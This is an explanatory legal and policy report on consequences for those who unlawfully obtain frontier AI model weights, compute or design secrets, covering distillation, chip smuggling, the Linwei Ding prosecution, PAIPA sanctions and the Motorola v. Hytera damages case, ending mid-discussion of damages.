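# Consequences for actors who obtain frontier AI model weights or computing power unlawfully

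## What counts as unlawful acquisition, and what can be done about it

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models of their time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them, and many keep their best models on servers they control, where customers pay to send requests and receive answers. Other companies, criminals and governments want the same capability without paying to develop it or asking permission. Some break in and copy files, some train their own models on a rival model's answers, and some train models using chips they had no right to buy.

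Preventing unlawful acquisition is a job for security engineers and export officials. Once prevention has failed, the questions are what should happen to the capability, the products built on it and the profits, and whether law or ethics can deny them to the wrongdoer and to later users. Courts and governments faced similar questions long before AI, over stolen radio software, stolen nuclear designs and medical data from prison camps. AI adds a difficulty because the stolen thing is a file that anyone can copy perfectly, and its influence passes into every later model trained on its outputs.

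### Weights and compute

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. These start out more or less random. Over weeks or months, the developer's computers feed the model enormous quantities of text, compare its predictions with the actual continuations, and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the predictions. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. Compute means the chips and machine time used to train a model or to run the finished one, which is called inference.

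Nearly all the money spent developing a model goes into producing its weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's readiness for AI threats, quotes researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, as saying that the weights combine the results of costly compute, collected data and better algorithms, so in some cases a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what training cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) gives a figure in the billions for the most powerful ones, including infrastructure and staff. A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, because filters and monitoring on the developer's servers do not apply to a copy running elsewhere.

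Running a copied model still takes chips, though, and there is a credible argument that this makes the weights less valuable than they seem. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that developers can improve performance either by spending more compute on training or by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in running compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute, so a hundredfold increase in running compute improves performance about as much as a 25-fold increase in training compute (10 to the power 1.4). Training is paid for once and benefits whoever holds the weights, but users must pay for running compute every time they use the model.

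If training stays at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, while running compute grows a hundredfold, a thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model. By Ord's figures, that cost falls by about three-quarters a year, so a training bill of $100 million would shrink to $25 million after one year and about $6 million after two. A thief who wanted to serve customers on the scale of the leading models would pay far more to run the model than they had saved on training.

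The argument holds if training plateaus, but Ord offered that as one scenario. In another, developers use the extra running compute during training, so the benefit ends up in the weights after all. Training bills in the billions do not suggest a plateau. The argument also assumes use at commercial scale. An intelligence service that wants to solve a few hundred hard problems, or find the flaws in one rival's software, does not need to serve millions of customers, so its running costs are modest. Heavy running costs therefore protect a model's market better than they protect national security. They also make stolen weights less useful without advanced chips, so a government that keeps those chips from a thief reduces the value of anything the thief has copied.

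### Five routes to a capability

People in this field use "theft" to describe at least five different acts, and the law treats them very differently.

Copying the weights without permission is the clearest case of unlawful acquisition. In the United States it is normally theft of a trade secret, meaning valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It is also a hacking offence if the thief broke into a computer. European law is largely similar. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post from the intellectual-property blog IPKat, lists weights among the things that can qualify as trade secrets there if they have commercial value and the company guards them. These laws are hard to enforce when a state ordered the theft, because that state will not prosecute it.

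The real legal dispute is over copying a model's outputs, or distillation. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, explained to a US Senate committee that this means prompting one model for outputs and using them as training data for another. Developers constantly do this with their own models. The dispute is about customers who do it with a competitor's model, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say Chinese firms have done. In Toner's account, the three companies complained that these customers had broken the terms of service, which is a breach of contract.

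LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, thinks a trade-secret claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed under current US law, and warns that the concept of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of terms. The IPKat post expresses doubt that outputs available to thousands of users can be secret, and notes that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it. Copyright does not help developers much either. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that copyright protects expression but not ideas or methods, and that a distiller never accesses the source code or the weights.

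Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* makes the best argument on the other side. It treats everything the model has learned as the secret, which the owner chose to make available only through controlled access. A distiller therefore extracts something the owner decided not to sell, unlike someone who takes apart a product they bought. Each side can cite US trade-secret law, whose definition of "improper means" includes misrepresentation but expressly excludes reverse engineering. Under that wording, a distiller who opens thousands of accounts under false names looks worse than one who only asks a lot of questions. But misrepresentation matters only if there was a secret to obtain, and LawAI and IPKat have the stronger case on that question.

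The White House has come close to conceding that much distillation is not yet clearly illegal, although other American officials talk as if the matter were settled. A White House memorandum said that existing computer-fraud and trade-secret statutes cannot cope with large-scale distillation, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. Yet in September 2026, US law-enforcement and intelligence officials accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American laboratories' intellectual property, according to Rozen and Vicens (2026) in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a bill to fill the legal gap, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Its critics object that the definition relies on breach of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can rewrite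 at will. They would prefer a test that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. Another bill, which The Korea Times described in October in *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026), would have the US standards agency NIST work with industry to define a "distillation attack".

Smuggling chips to evade export controls, the rules under which the US Commerce Department decides who may receive advanced chips, is a crime in the United States. A company in China that buys a smuggled chip breaks an American rule, but the purchase does not in itself break a Chinese one. The American rules also keep changing. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce rule has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip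 Exports to China*). An operator can need a licence even for chips already on site if it starts using them for such a customer. A Chinese company's training run in a third country could therefore have needed no licence in October but required one in December. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the department license the remote use of chips directly. In early December, three further bills on chips and chip-making equipment were about to be added to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

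Hijacking is simpler, since using someone else's computing account without permission is an offence almost everywhere. In its newest form, "LLMjacking", criminals steal a company's credentials for a large language model, resell the access and leave the victim with the bill. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google's incident responders as reporting fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Criminals get a lot of model use this way but very little training, and nobody could build a frontier model before the victim noticed.

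Design secrets are the code, training methods, data and unpublished results behind a model. A rival that obtains them can skip the research but must still pay for training. In May 2026, OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) recorded that hackers had taken 450 repositories of code and training data from the French developer Mistral and threatened to leak them if they found no buyer. Mistral confirmed a breach and said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, alleging that the engineer had hidden a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026) adds that OpenAI found no indication of improper access to weights or source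 code. Prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting conversations, so they need not show that anyone learned anything useful. Taking documents or recordings is plainly unlawful, but it is much harder to classify the knowledge an engineer remembers and takes to a new job.

A saboteur corrupts a rival's training data, damages its code or disables its machines, and gains because the rival falls behind. Criminal and civil law in most countries forbid this between companies, though an insider's authorised access can complicate the case. The law on covert action between states is much vaguer. Giving back what one took is a less suitable remedy for sabotage than for the other routes, because the saboteur takes nothing and its own model may be entirely its own work.

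### Confirmed thefts and the state of security

For a subject that so many officials discuss, the record of stolen weights is very short. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. (Weights had leaked before then, after developers shared them with outsiders.)

One confirmed exposure has come to light since, at a company that is not a frontier developer. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. It later confirmed that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* also lists some customers' model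 weights among the losses. Sources differ on which break-in exposed the models. Claims Journal ties them to the earlier one, while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, places the wider loss of customer data in the later one, when the intruders got in through an outside cloud provider. According to 杨, the gang wanted access tokens to resell, so the exposure of the incomplete models seems to have been incidental.

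As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights. This is weak evidence that none has occurred. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a victim that does notice has reason to stay silent to avoid alarming investors and customers. A government that held stolen weights would run them on closed servers and keep quiet about it.

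On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for the security of AI developers. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic hackers, level 3 organised criminals and insiders, level 4 most operations by the leading state services, and level 5 those services' top-priority operations. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. The companies' responses make the report more credible. Anthropic told the Financial Times that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, according to ProtoThema, and OpenAI said only that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. Mehta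 (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that Anthropic had already admitted the gap in a risk report in August.

If the ratings are right, states are the thieves most likely to succeed and the hardest for courts to reach. This may be why specialists rank deterrence so highly. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs by importance. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first, above every technical measure. However, deterrence works only if a state expects consequences that it wants to avoid.

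### The possible responses

There are six broad candidates. They run roughly in order of how far each reaches beyond the person who did the deed.

1. Punish the person. A prosecutor goes after whoever took the file or planted the device. The OpenAI engineer faces at most five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. Punishment does nothing to a capability that has already moved on.
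2. Take the profit. A court can order disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up the gains that the wrong caused. Often the main gain is a head start, the time saved compared with lawful independent development, and somebody has to put a price on it.
3. Destroy the model. Model deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement, is an order to destroy a model because of how its maker produced it. It works on the copies that the defendant holds and admits to holding.
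4. Bar its sale or use. An injunction or an import ban leaves the model in existence and closes a market to it. Customers who have built on the model share the cost.
5. Sanction those who benefit. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom nobody may export controlled goods without a licence. Blocking sanctions go further: they freeze a party's property within US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with it. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, or PAIPA, provides for sanctions on foreigners who commit significant trade-secret theft and also on those who knowingly benefit from it. As of October 2026 the US government had put no Chinese model company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.
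6. Refuse recognition. States sometimes decline to treat the result of an unlawful act as lawful, most familiarly when one state seizes another's territory. Applied to AI, this would mean denying the holder of a stolen capability the standing that a lawful developer would have. The model would run just as well.

The measures further down the list depend less on the wrongdoer's cooperation. The US government needs a person in custody to imprison them, but it can impose sanctions by its own decision. These measures also place more of the burden on people who did nothing wrong, and they require weaker proof. An American jury must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court asks only what is more likely than not. The committee that runs the Entity List can act without a trial if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that a party threatens US security or foreign policy.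 何 reports that critics have the same worry about the model-theft bill, which would create a public list of distillation attackers. They fear that the list would rest on what AI companies choose to disclose, and want a public summary of the evidence behind each name.

### Three questions for every case

The consequences may fall on the employee who copied the files, the company that hired the employee, the investors who funded that company, or its later customers. The party a court can reach is seldom the one that gained most.

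A large fine can still leave the wrongdoer with a net gain, and an order to delete a model can come after the company has trained its successor. It is therefore worth checking, in each case, what the wrongdoer still had after the courts and agencies had finished.

Taint is the claim that people should treat a model, product or profit as wrongful because a wrong went into making it. The evidence for it depends heavily on what the wrong was. Copied weights match the original number for number, at least until someone trains them further. Distillation may leave account logs and make one model resemble the other, but models also pick up one another's phrases innocently from the public web. A victim of sabotage has to show how far its work would have got otherwise. Smuggled chips leave no mark on the weights they help to train, so the proof has to come from shipping papers, serial numbers and witnesses.

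## Linwei Ding: the thief, his company and its investors

One of the fullest public records of a theft from a frontier developer concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Ding copied design documents for the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train its models, but he took no weights. American prosecutors, a federal judge and the State Department have since dealt with Ding, his start-up and its investors, and have reached rather different views of how much the theft mattered.

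### What Ding took

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A member of Google's security team testified at the trial that the pasting removed the author names and folder labels that the company's leak-detection software relied on. The Wire China covered the trial in detail.

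News reports describe the theft as anything from 500 files to 14,000 pages. Most of these numbers are compatible, because they count different things or come from different stages of the case. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the lowest figure, more than 500 confidential files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) puts the number at more than 1,000. By the trial, the total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors called only 105 of these documents secret. Those documents contain 2,425 pages, about a sixth of the total, which many reports give as "more than 2,000 pages". Prosecutors sorted them into seven categories, such as the internal specifications of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands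 of them work together. They charged each category once as theft and once as espionage, for a total of fourteen counts.

Ding was meanwhile looking for work in China, and in mid-2022 he accepted a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). Its chairman asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal library, and then asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. He was half right, because engineers can take their general skills to a new job, but a secret they have memorised is still a secret.

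In spring 2023 Ding and the chairman pitched their project to several large Chinese venture firms, which turned it down, one of them because it wanted more technical detail. Ding left and founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which had two full-time employees and one part-timer. It planned to sell software that would run thousands of AI chips as a single supercomputer. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that trains start-ups and normally buys 7 per cent of each for $300,000. On 20 November 2023 he signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital. Four days later, while still employed by Google, he told an audience of investors in Beijing that Zhisuan would replicate and upgrade Google's platform.

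Google nearly missed all of this. Its security staff noticed a later batch of uploads, and on 8 December 2023 an investigator had Ding sign an affidavit that he had deleted every copy, then closed the case. Ding still had more than 1,000 files, which is a reason to distrust any remedy that depends on a wrongdoer's word about what they have deleted. Three weeks later somebody told Google about the Beijing pitch. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

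At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that Ding had taken notes for his own use. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anybody or opened them after uploading them, though he downloaded them to a personal laptop in December 2023. The jury took about three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported on 29 January.

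### Why the espionage convictions failed

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison per count. For economic espionage, the maximum is fifteen years, and prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant knew or intended that the offence would benefit a foreign government, its agent, or its "instrumentality" (a body that a foreign government substantially owns or controls).

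Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors had to prove only Ding's state of mind. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* therefore overstates the requirement when it attributes the outcome to prosecutors' failure to prove that Ding was working for China.

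They had a good deal of evidence about that, but it dated from after April 2023, when the charged theft ended. In November 2023 Ding circulated a presentation citing Chinese state policy on AI. In December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure, and a Zhisuan memo listed state agencies and universities as intended customers. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

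Prosecutors answered that Ding had formed the whole plan by May 2022, when the uploads began. They also argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same continuing crime, which would have put the theft and the intent in the same month. Chhabria found the evidence for the early plan too weak and said that prosecutors had never presented the December theory to the jury. Ding's lawyer told Chhabria that a few sentences at trial could have fixed the problem.

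That may be too generous to the prosecution's case. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the 20 August ruling that acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In it, Chhabria also wrote that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government or suggested that he meant to give officials the secrets. Even the late evidence "merely suggested" an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". A state agency would benefit from buying a working supercomputing platform, but Ding had not built one, and prosecutors would still have had to show that the stolen documents were going to be part of the deal.

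Timing matters in other cases too, because someone who copies a model before looking for a government buyer may be guilty only of ordinary theft, unless prosecutors can charge a later act, such as the sale, as a separate offence.

The seven theft convictions remained in place. In June Chhabria had refused Ding a new trial on them, citing "overwhelming evidence" that he meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Ding was still appealing against his conviction on 19 October, when MLex published *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

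### The price of a theft that earned nothing

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement, while the probation office had recommended six months at most, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) and the Soha report put it at $2,500.

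The day missing from Ding's sentence may matter more to him than the fine. He has been a permanent resident of the United States since 2021, and American immigration law treats a theft offence with a sentence of a year or more as an "aggravated felony", which normally leads to deportation.

Seventy months and three months are so far apart for the same facts because federal sentencing guidelines, which advise judges without binding them, base the punishment for theft mostly on the victim's loss. The court starts at offence level 6 and adds levels according to the loss the thief caused or intended, whichever is greater. When Chhabria sentenced Ding, an intended loss of $10 million would have added 20 levels, for a range of 63 to 78 months for a first offender. A loss above $550 million would have added 30. With no proven loss, the court adds few levels, and a first offender at level 8 or below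 has a range of zero to six months.

That was Ding's sentencing range. His lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he had intended one, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They could cite Judge Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going. Chhabria nevertheless thought the range too low for the seriousness of what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and imposed a sentence roughly twice its upper end. In August he had called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported, but at the sentencing he called it "systematic" and "brazen". Both descriptions can be true, because Ding copied the documents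 methodically but was very bad at running a start-up.

It is hard to say what loss figure would have been right. The sentencing guidelines let a court value a trade secret by what it cost to develop. For Google's AI infrastructure, that would probably have put Ding near the top of the loss table, as if he had destroyed the designs, when Google still had them. A figure of zero would also be wrong, because it would reward Ding for being caught early and for running his business badly. The most sensible measure is probably the time the documents would have saved a competent rival, but prosecutors would have needed evidence of that, and the defence's expert had testified that the documents were not enough to copy the system.

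Someone who stole model weights would find this defence much harder to use, because a copied model is already built. But an intelligence service that ran stolen weights on its own servers would sell nothing and take no customers from the developer, so a court would again have to choose between the full cost of development and something close to zero.

In a similar Google case in 2020, the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who had taken files on self-driving cars, was sentenced to 18 months in prison, fined $95,000 and ordered to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Both restitution orders are far smaller than what Google spent on the technology. Restitution can cover what a victim spends on helping an investigation, and Ding's probably reflects those costs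 more than the value of the secrets. A civil court can order a company to give up profits from a stolen secret, as one did in Motorola v. Hytera, but Zhisuan has no known profits.

### How PAIPA works

Neither Zhisuan nor MiraclePlus was a defendant in the criminal case, and American prosecutors have struggled to hold companies in China to account. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, and three of its subsidiaries, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports. PAIPA, the 2022 law on trade-secret theft, uses sanctions instead. The Act requires the president to report to Congress every year on the foreign people and companies that fall into any of these groups:

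- those who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets from an American person or company
- those who gave such a theft significant financial, material or technological support
- companies that any of the above own or control, or that act on their behalf
- the chief executives and directors of any company that took part, benefited or gave support.

"Knowingly" here also covers people who should have known. The word appears only in the first group, so as the Act is worded, a financial backer who knew nothing about a theft can still fall into the second.

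The Act does not define "significant", but it covers only thefts that happened after it became law on 5 January 2023. The theft must also have contributed materially to a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to lead to one.

Once the president has named a company, the president must impose at least five sanctions from a list of twelve or waive them in the national interest. Some are severe, such as freezing the company's property, cutting it off from American banks or putting it on the Entity List. Others would have little effect on a Chinese start-up, such as denying it help from the US Export-Import Bank. A named individual faces a property freeze and a ban on entering the United States.

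Nobody used the Act for three years. Its first targets, on 24 February 2026, were the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Matrix and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Matrix trades as Operation Zero and deals in "zero-day exploits", methods of breaking into software through flaws that nobody has yet patched. The U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) reports that an employee of an American defence contractor stole eight such exploits between 2022 and 2025. The Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk's network on the same day under a separate executive order on cyberattacks, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*.

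Operation Zero was an easy first case for the sanctions. It advertised that it resold exploits to customers including the Russian government, so few people would worry that the sanctions had hit an innocent party. A stolen exploit also works as soon as the buyer has it.

The second use went much further. On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three funds that MiraclePlus manages. Its stated reason, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *US Blacklists Sam Altman’s Old Y Combinator China Pick* (2026), was that Ding had advertised his knowledge of Google's internal systems to MiraclePlus, and that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital for a stake. The Act can't be used against Ding himself while he keeps his green card, because it applies only to foreigners and counts permanent residents as Americans.

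MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan. It said that the sanctions came without warning and that it was seeking their removal through "candid communication", according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Its denial and the signed agreement can both be true if the money was never paid, or if MiraclePlus means that an affiliate invested instead. Beijing rejected the sanctions, and on 26 October it published its own draft trade-secret rules.

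PAIPA fits Ding's theft awkwardly. He had uploaded 55 of the 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets by the end of July 2022, and PAIPA did not become law until January 2023. The sanctions therefore have to be based on the later uploads or on the download of December 2023. The significant threat that PAIPA requires is also hard to see, because the FBI seized Ding's devices and searched his accounts in January 2024, and nobody has shown that a copy reached anyone else. Judge Chhabria's acquittal does not bind the State Department, since PAIPA requires neither a link to a foreign government nor proof beyond reasonable doubt. But his findings that the scheme was feeble and had no product still count as evidence.

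PAIPA also requires a trade secret, so it is doubtful whether it could be used against distillation. American officials have nonetheless considered sanctions on Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

### Should investors pay for a founder's theft?

MiraclePlus can fairly claim to be among those Ding deceived. According to prosecutors, he sent it a demonstration video of technology that Google had built. He also named as a referee a Google vice-president he had never met, and gave an email address he had created himself. When a MiraclePlus intern wrote to arrange a call, a reply in the vice-president's name agreed to help, and the next day Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. An investor who thinks a senior Google executive is recommending a founder has some reason to believe that Google does not object.

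MiraclePlus could, however, have noticed a problem without realizing that the referee was fake. Ding's slides promised to replicate Google's platform, and MiraclePlus published its own summary of his pitch the next day. An investor who hears a promise to copy a particular company's system ought to ask where the designs will come from, even though founders often boast about their former employers and may lawfully sell their experience.

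The case for deterrence is stronger than the case for blame. A year in an American prison may discourage engineers who live in the United States, but it won't discourage a fund or company in China that stands to gain if the next engineer is more competent and leaves the country before being caught. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* makes the general point that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the beneficiaries are overseas. Zhisuan has only a handful of staff and probably has little that the US government can take. MiraclePlus, however, has a large portfolio and a reputation to protect, and other Chinese investors will notice what happens to it.

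Deterrence works, however, only if investors know what to do differently. The State Department gave MiraclePlus no warning, and no investor can inspect a founder's private cloud storage. The easiest way for a Chinese fund to stay safe is to refuse anyone who has worked at an American AI company. Some officials in Washington might welcome that, but it would mostly hurt people who have stolen nothing.

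Sanctions on MiraclePlus could also affect companies it has backed. It has invested in SiliconFlow, which runs AI models for customers, and the robot maker AgiBot, and both are considering listings in Hong Kong. If the State Department froze MiraclePlus's assets, the freeze would automatically extend only to companies that sanctioned parties together own at least half of, so a 7 per cent stake would not bring either company under it. Banks and underwriters may still hesitate to work with a company that has a sanctioned shareholder.

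It would be fairer to judge an investor by what it did after it found out. Prosecutors made their allegations against Ding public in March 2024, more than two and a half years before the sanctions. An investor that gave up its stake at that point kept no benefit from the theft, and punishing it mainly teaches other funds to avoid engineers from Google. An investor that kept its shares and continued to help the company chose to keep a benefit that it had good reason to think came from theft. The State Department's reasons, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, concern only Ding's application and the seed money, both from 2023. If MiraclePlus gets its talks, a good first question would be what it did with its stake after March 2024.

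## Motorola v. Hytera: dividing profits between stolen and original work

Linwei Ding's start-up has no known sales, so no court has had to calculate what it earned. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, spent about ten years selling products that combined stolen Motorola software with a lot of its own engineering. American courts have been deciding since 2017 how much of the money Hytera may keep. Most of the questions they have faced would also arise if a company built a business on stolen model weights.

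### How Motorola's code got into Hytera's radios

Motorola Solutions and Hytera are the two main competitors in the world market for police and fire brigade radios. By 2007 Hytera had spent three years on a digital radio without producing a working prototype. That June its chief executive approached G.S. Kok, an engineer at Motorola's Malaysian branch, and offered 600,000 Hytera shares, later worth about $2.5 million. Kok helped Hytera hire two colleagues, who downloaded more than 10,000 technical documents, including source code, before leaving Motorola. One of the two secretly drew salaries from both companies and chose documents to answer specific questions from Hytera.

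Hytera's engineers put some of the code straight into their products and rewrote other parts to hide where it came from. They also copied small coding errors, which appeared in exactly the same places in Hytera's software as in Motorola's. Between 2010 and 2014 Hytera launched a line of radios that worked just like Motorola's.

These are the facts as the courts found them, in opinions reprinted with Hytera's request that the Supreme Court take the case. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Cloern, Loughran and colleagues, 2025), written by Hytera's lawyers, gives a milder account. It says that Hytera learned of the thefts only when Motorola sued in 2017, and that Motorola had suspected Kok's team from the start but waited until Hytera was a serious rival. But the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, found that Hytera's chief executive had personally solicited the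 thefts. By the time of that ruling, Hytera was disputing only how much it owed.

### From $764.6 million to $407.4 million

Motorola relied on the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which lets companies sue for trade-secret theft in federal court, but it could use the act only for sales after 11 May 2016. For earlier sales it relied on copyright in the source code. In February 2020, after a trial of three and a half months, the jury deliberated for about two hours and awarded Motorola everything it had been allowed to ask for: $345.8 million in compensation and $418.8 million in punitive damages.

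Judge Charles Norgle cut the total by about $221 million, to $543.7 million, because he found that the jury had counted one gain twice. It had awarded Motorola both the $135.8 million in profits that Hytera earned after May 2016 and the $73.6 million that Hytera saved on research. If Hytera had paid for the research, its profits would have been that much lower, so an order to hand over the profits already takes the saving away. Removing the $73.6 million also reduced the punitive damages, which the DTSA caps at twice the compensation.

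In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit treated the two laws differently, and rejected copyright damages for Hytera's foreign sales. American copyright law covers foreign sales only if an infringement inside the United States led to them. Motorola argued that the engineers had copied code from its server in Illinois, but Motorola also kept copies on servers abroad, including one in Malaysia, and could not show which server the engineers had used. The judges expected the $136.3 million copyright award to fall to roughly a tenth of that amount. An AI developer that keeps copies of its weights in foreign data centres would have the same problem if it sued for copyright infringement.

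The DTSA award of $135.8 million, plus $271.6 million in punitive damages, survived in full and covered worldwide sales. An older section of the same chapter of federal law applies to conduct abroad if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States. Hytera had promoted its radios at American trade shows, which the court counted as using the stolen secrets there. A foreign AI company that marketed a stolen model in the United States could therefore owe its worldwide profits.

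Cloern and colleagues object that an "offense" is a crime, and that the chapter was almost entirely criminal when Congress wrote this section in 1996. They have a point, because the Supreme Court observed in 2015 that nobody could find the word used for a civil wrong in that part of federal law. The Seventh Circuit answered that the section covers the whole chapter, including the civil claim Congress added later, and that Congress had said it was worried about theft around the world. That answer explains what Congress wanted better than it explains the word Congress used. The ruling was still in force when the trial court returned to the case in August 2025.

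### Three ways to measure the gain

Under the DTSA, a court can base its award on the thief's profits, the owner's losses plus whatever else the thief gained, or a reasonable royalty.

To calculate the profits, Motorola's expert started with the $734.1 million in revenue that Hytera had earned from the disputed radios by June 2019. The expert subtracted the costs that rise with each radio sold, such as manufacturing and sales staff, which left $272 million. Hytera made about half of that after May 2016. Hytera also wanted to deduct its research spending, which its expert put at $79.6 million. Norgle refused because Hytera had produced new figures in the middle of the trial that assigned more research to the disputed radios than its original records had.

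The second calculation adds the research costs Hytera avoided to the profits Motorola lost on sales that went to Hytera, which Norgle put at $86.2 million. Motorola's witnesses estimated that the stolen technology had taken about 18,400 engineer-months to develop. At Motorola's average cost of $6,391 a month, that comes to $117.8 million. At $3,992, the cost of Motorola's engineers in China, it comes to $73.6 million, the figure Norgle accepted. Hytera's expert argued for 7,920 engineer-months at $1,638 each, which gives about $13 million.

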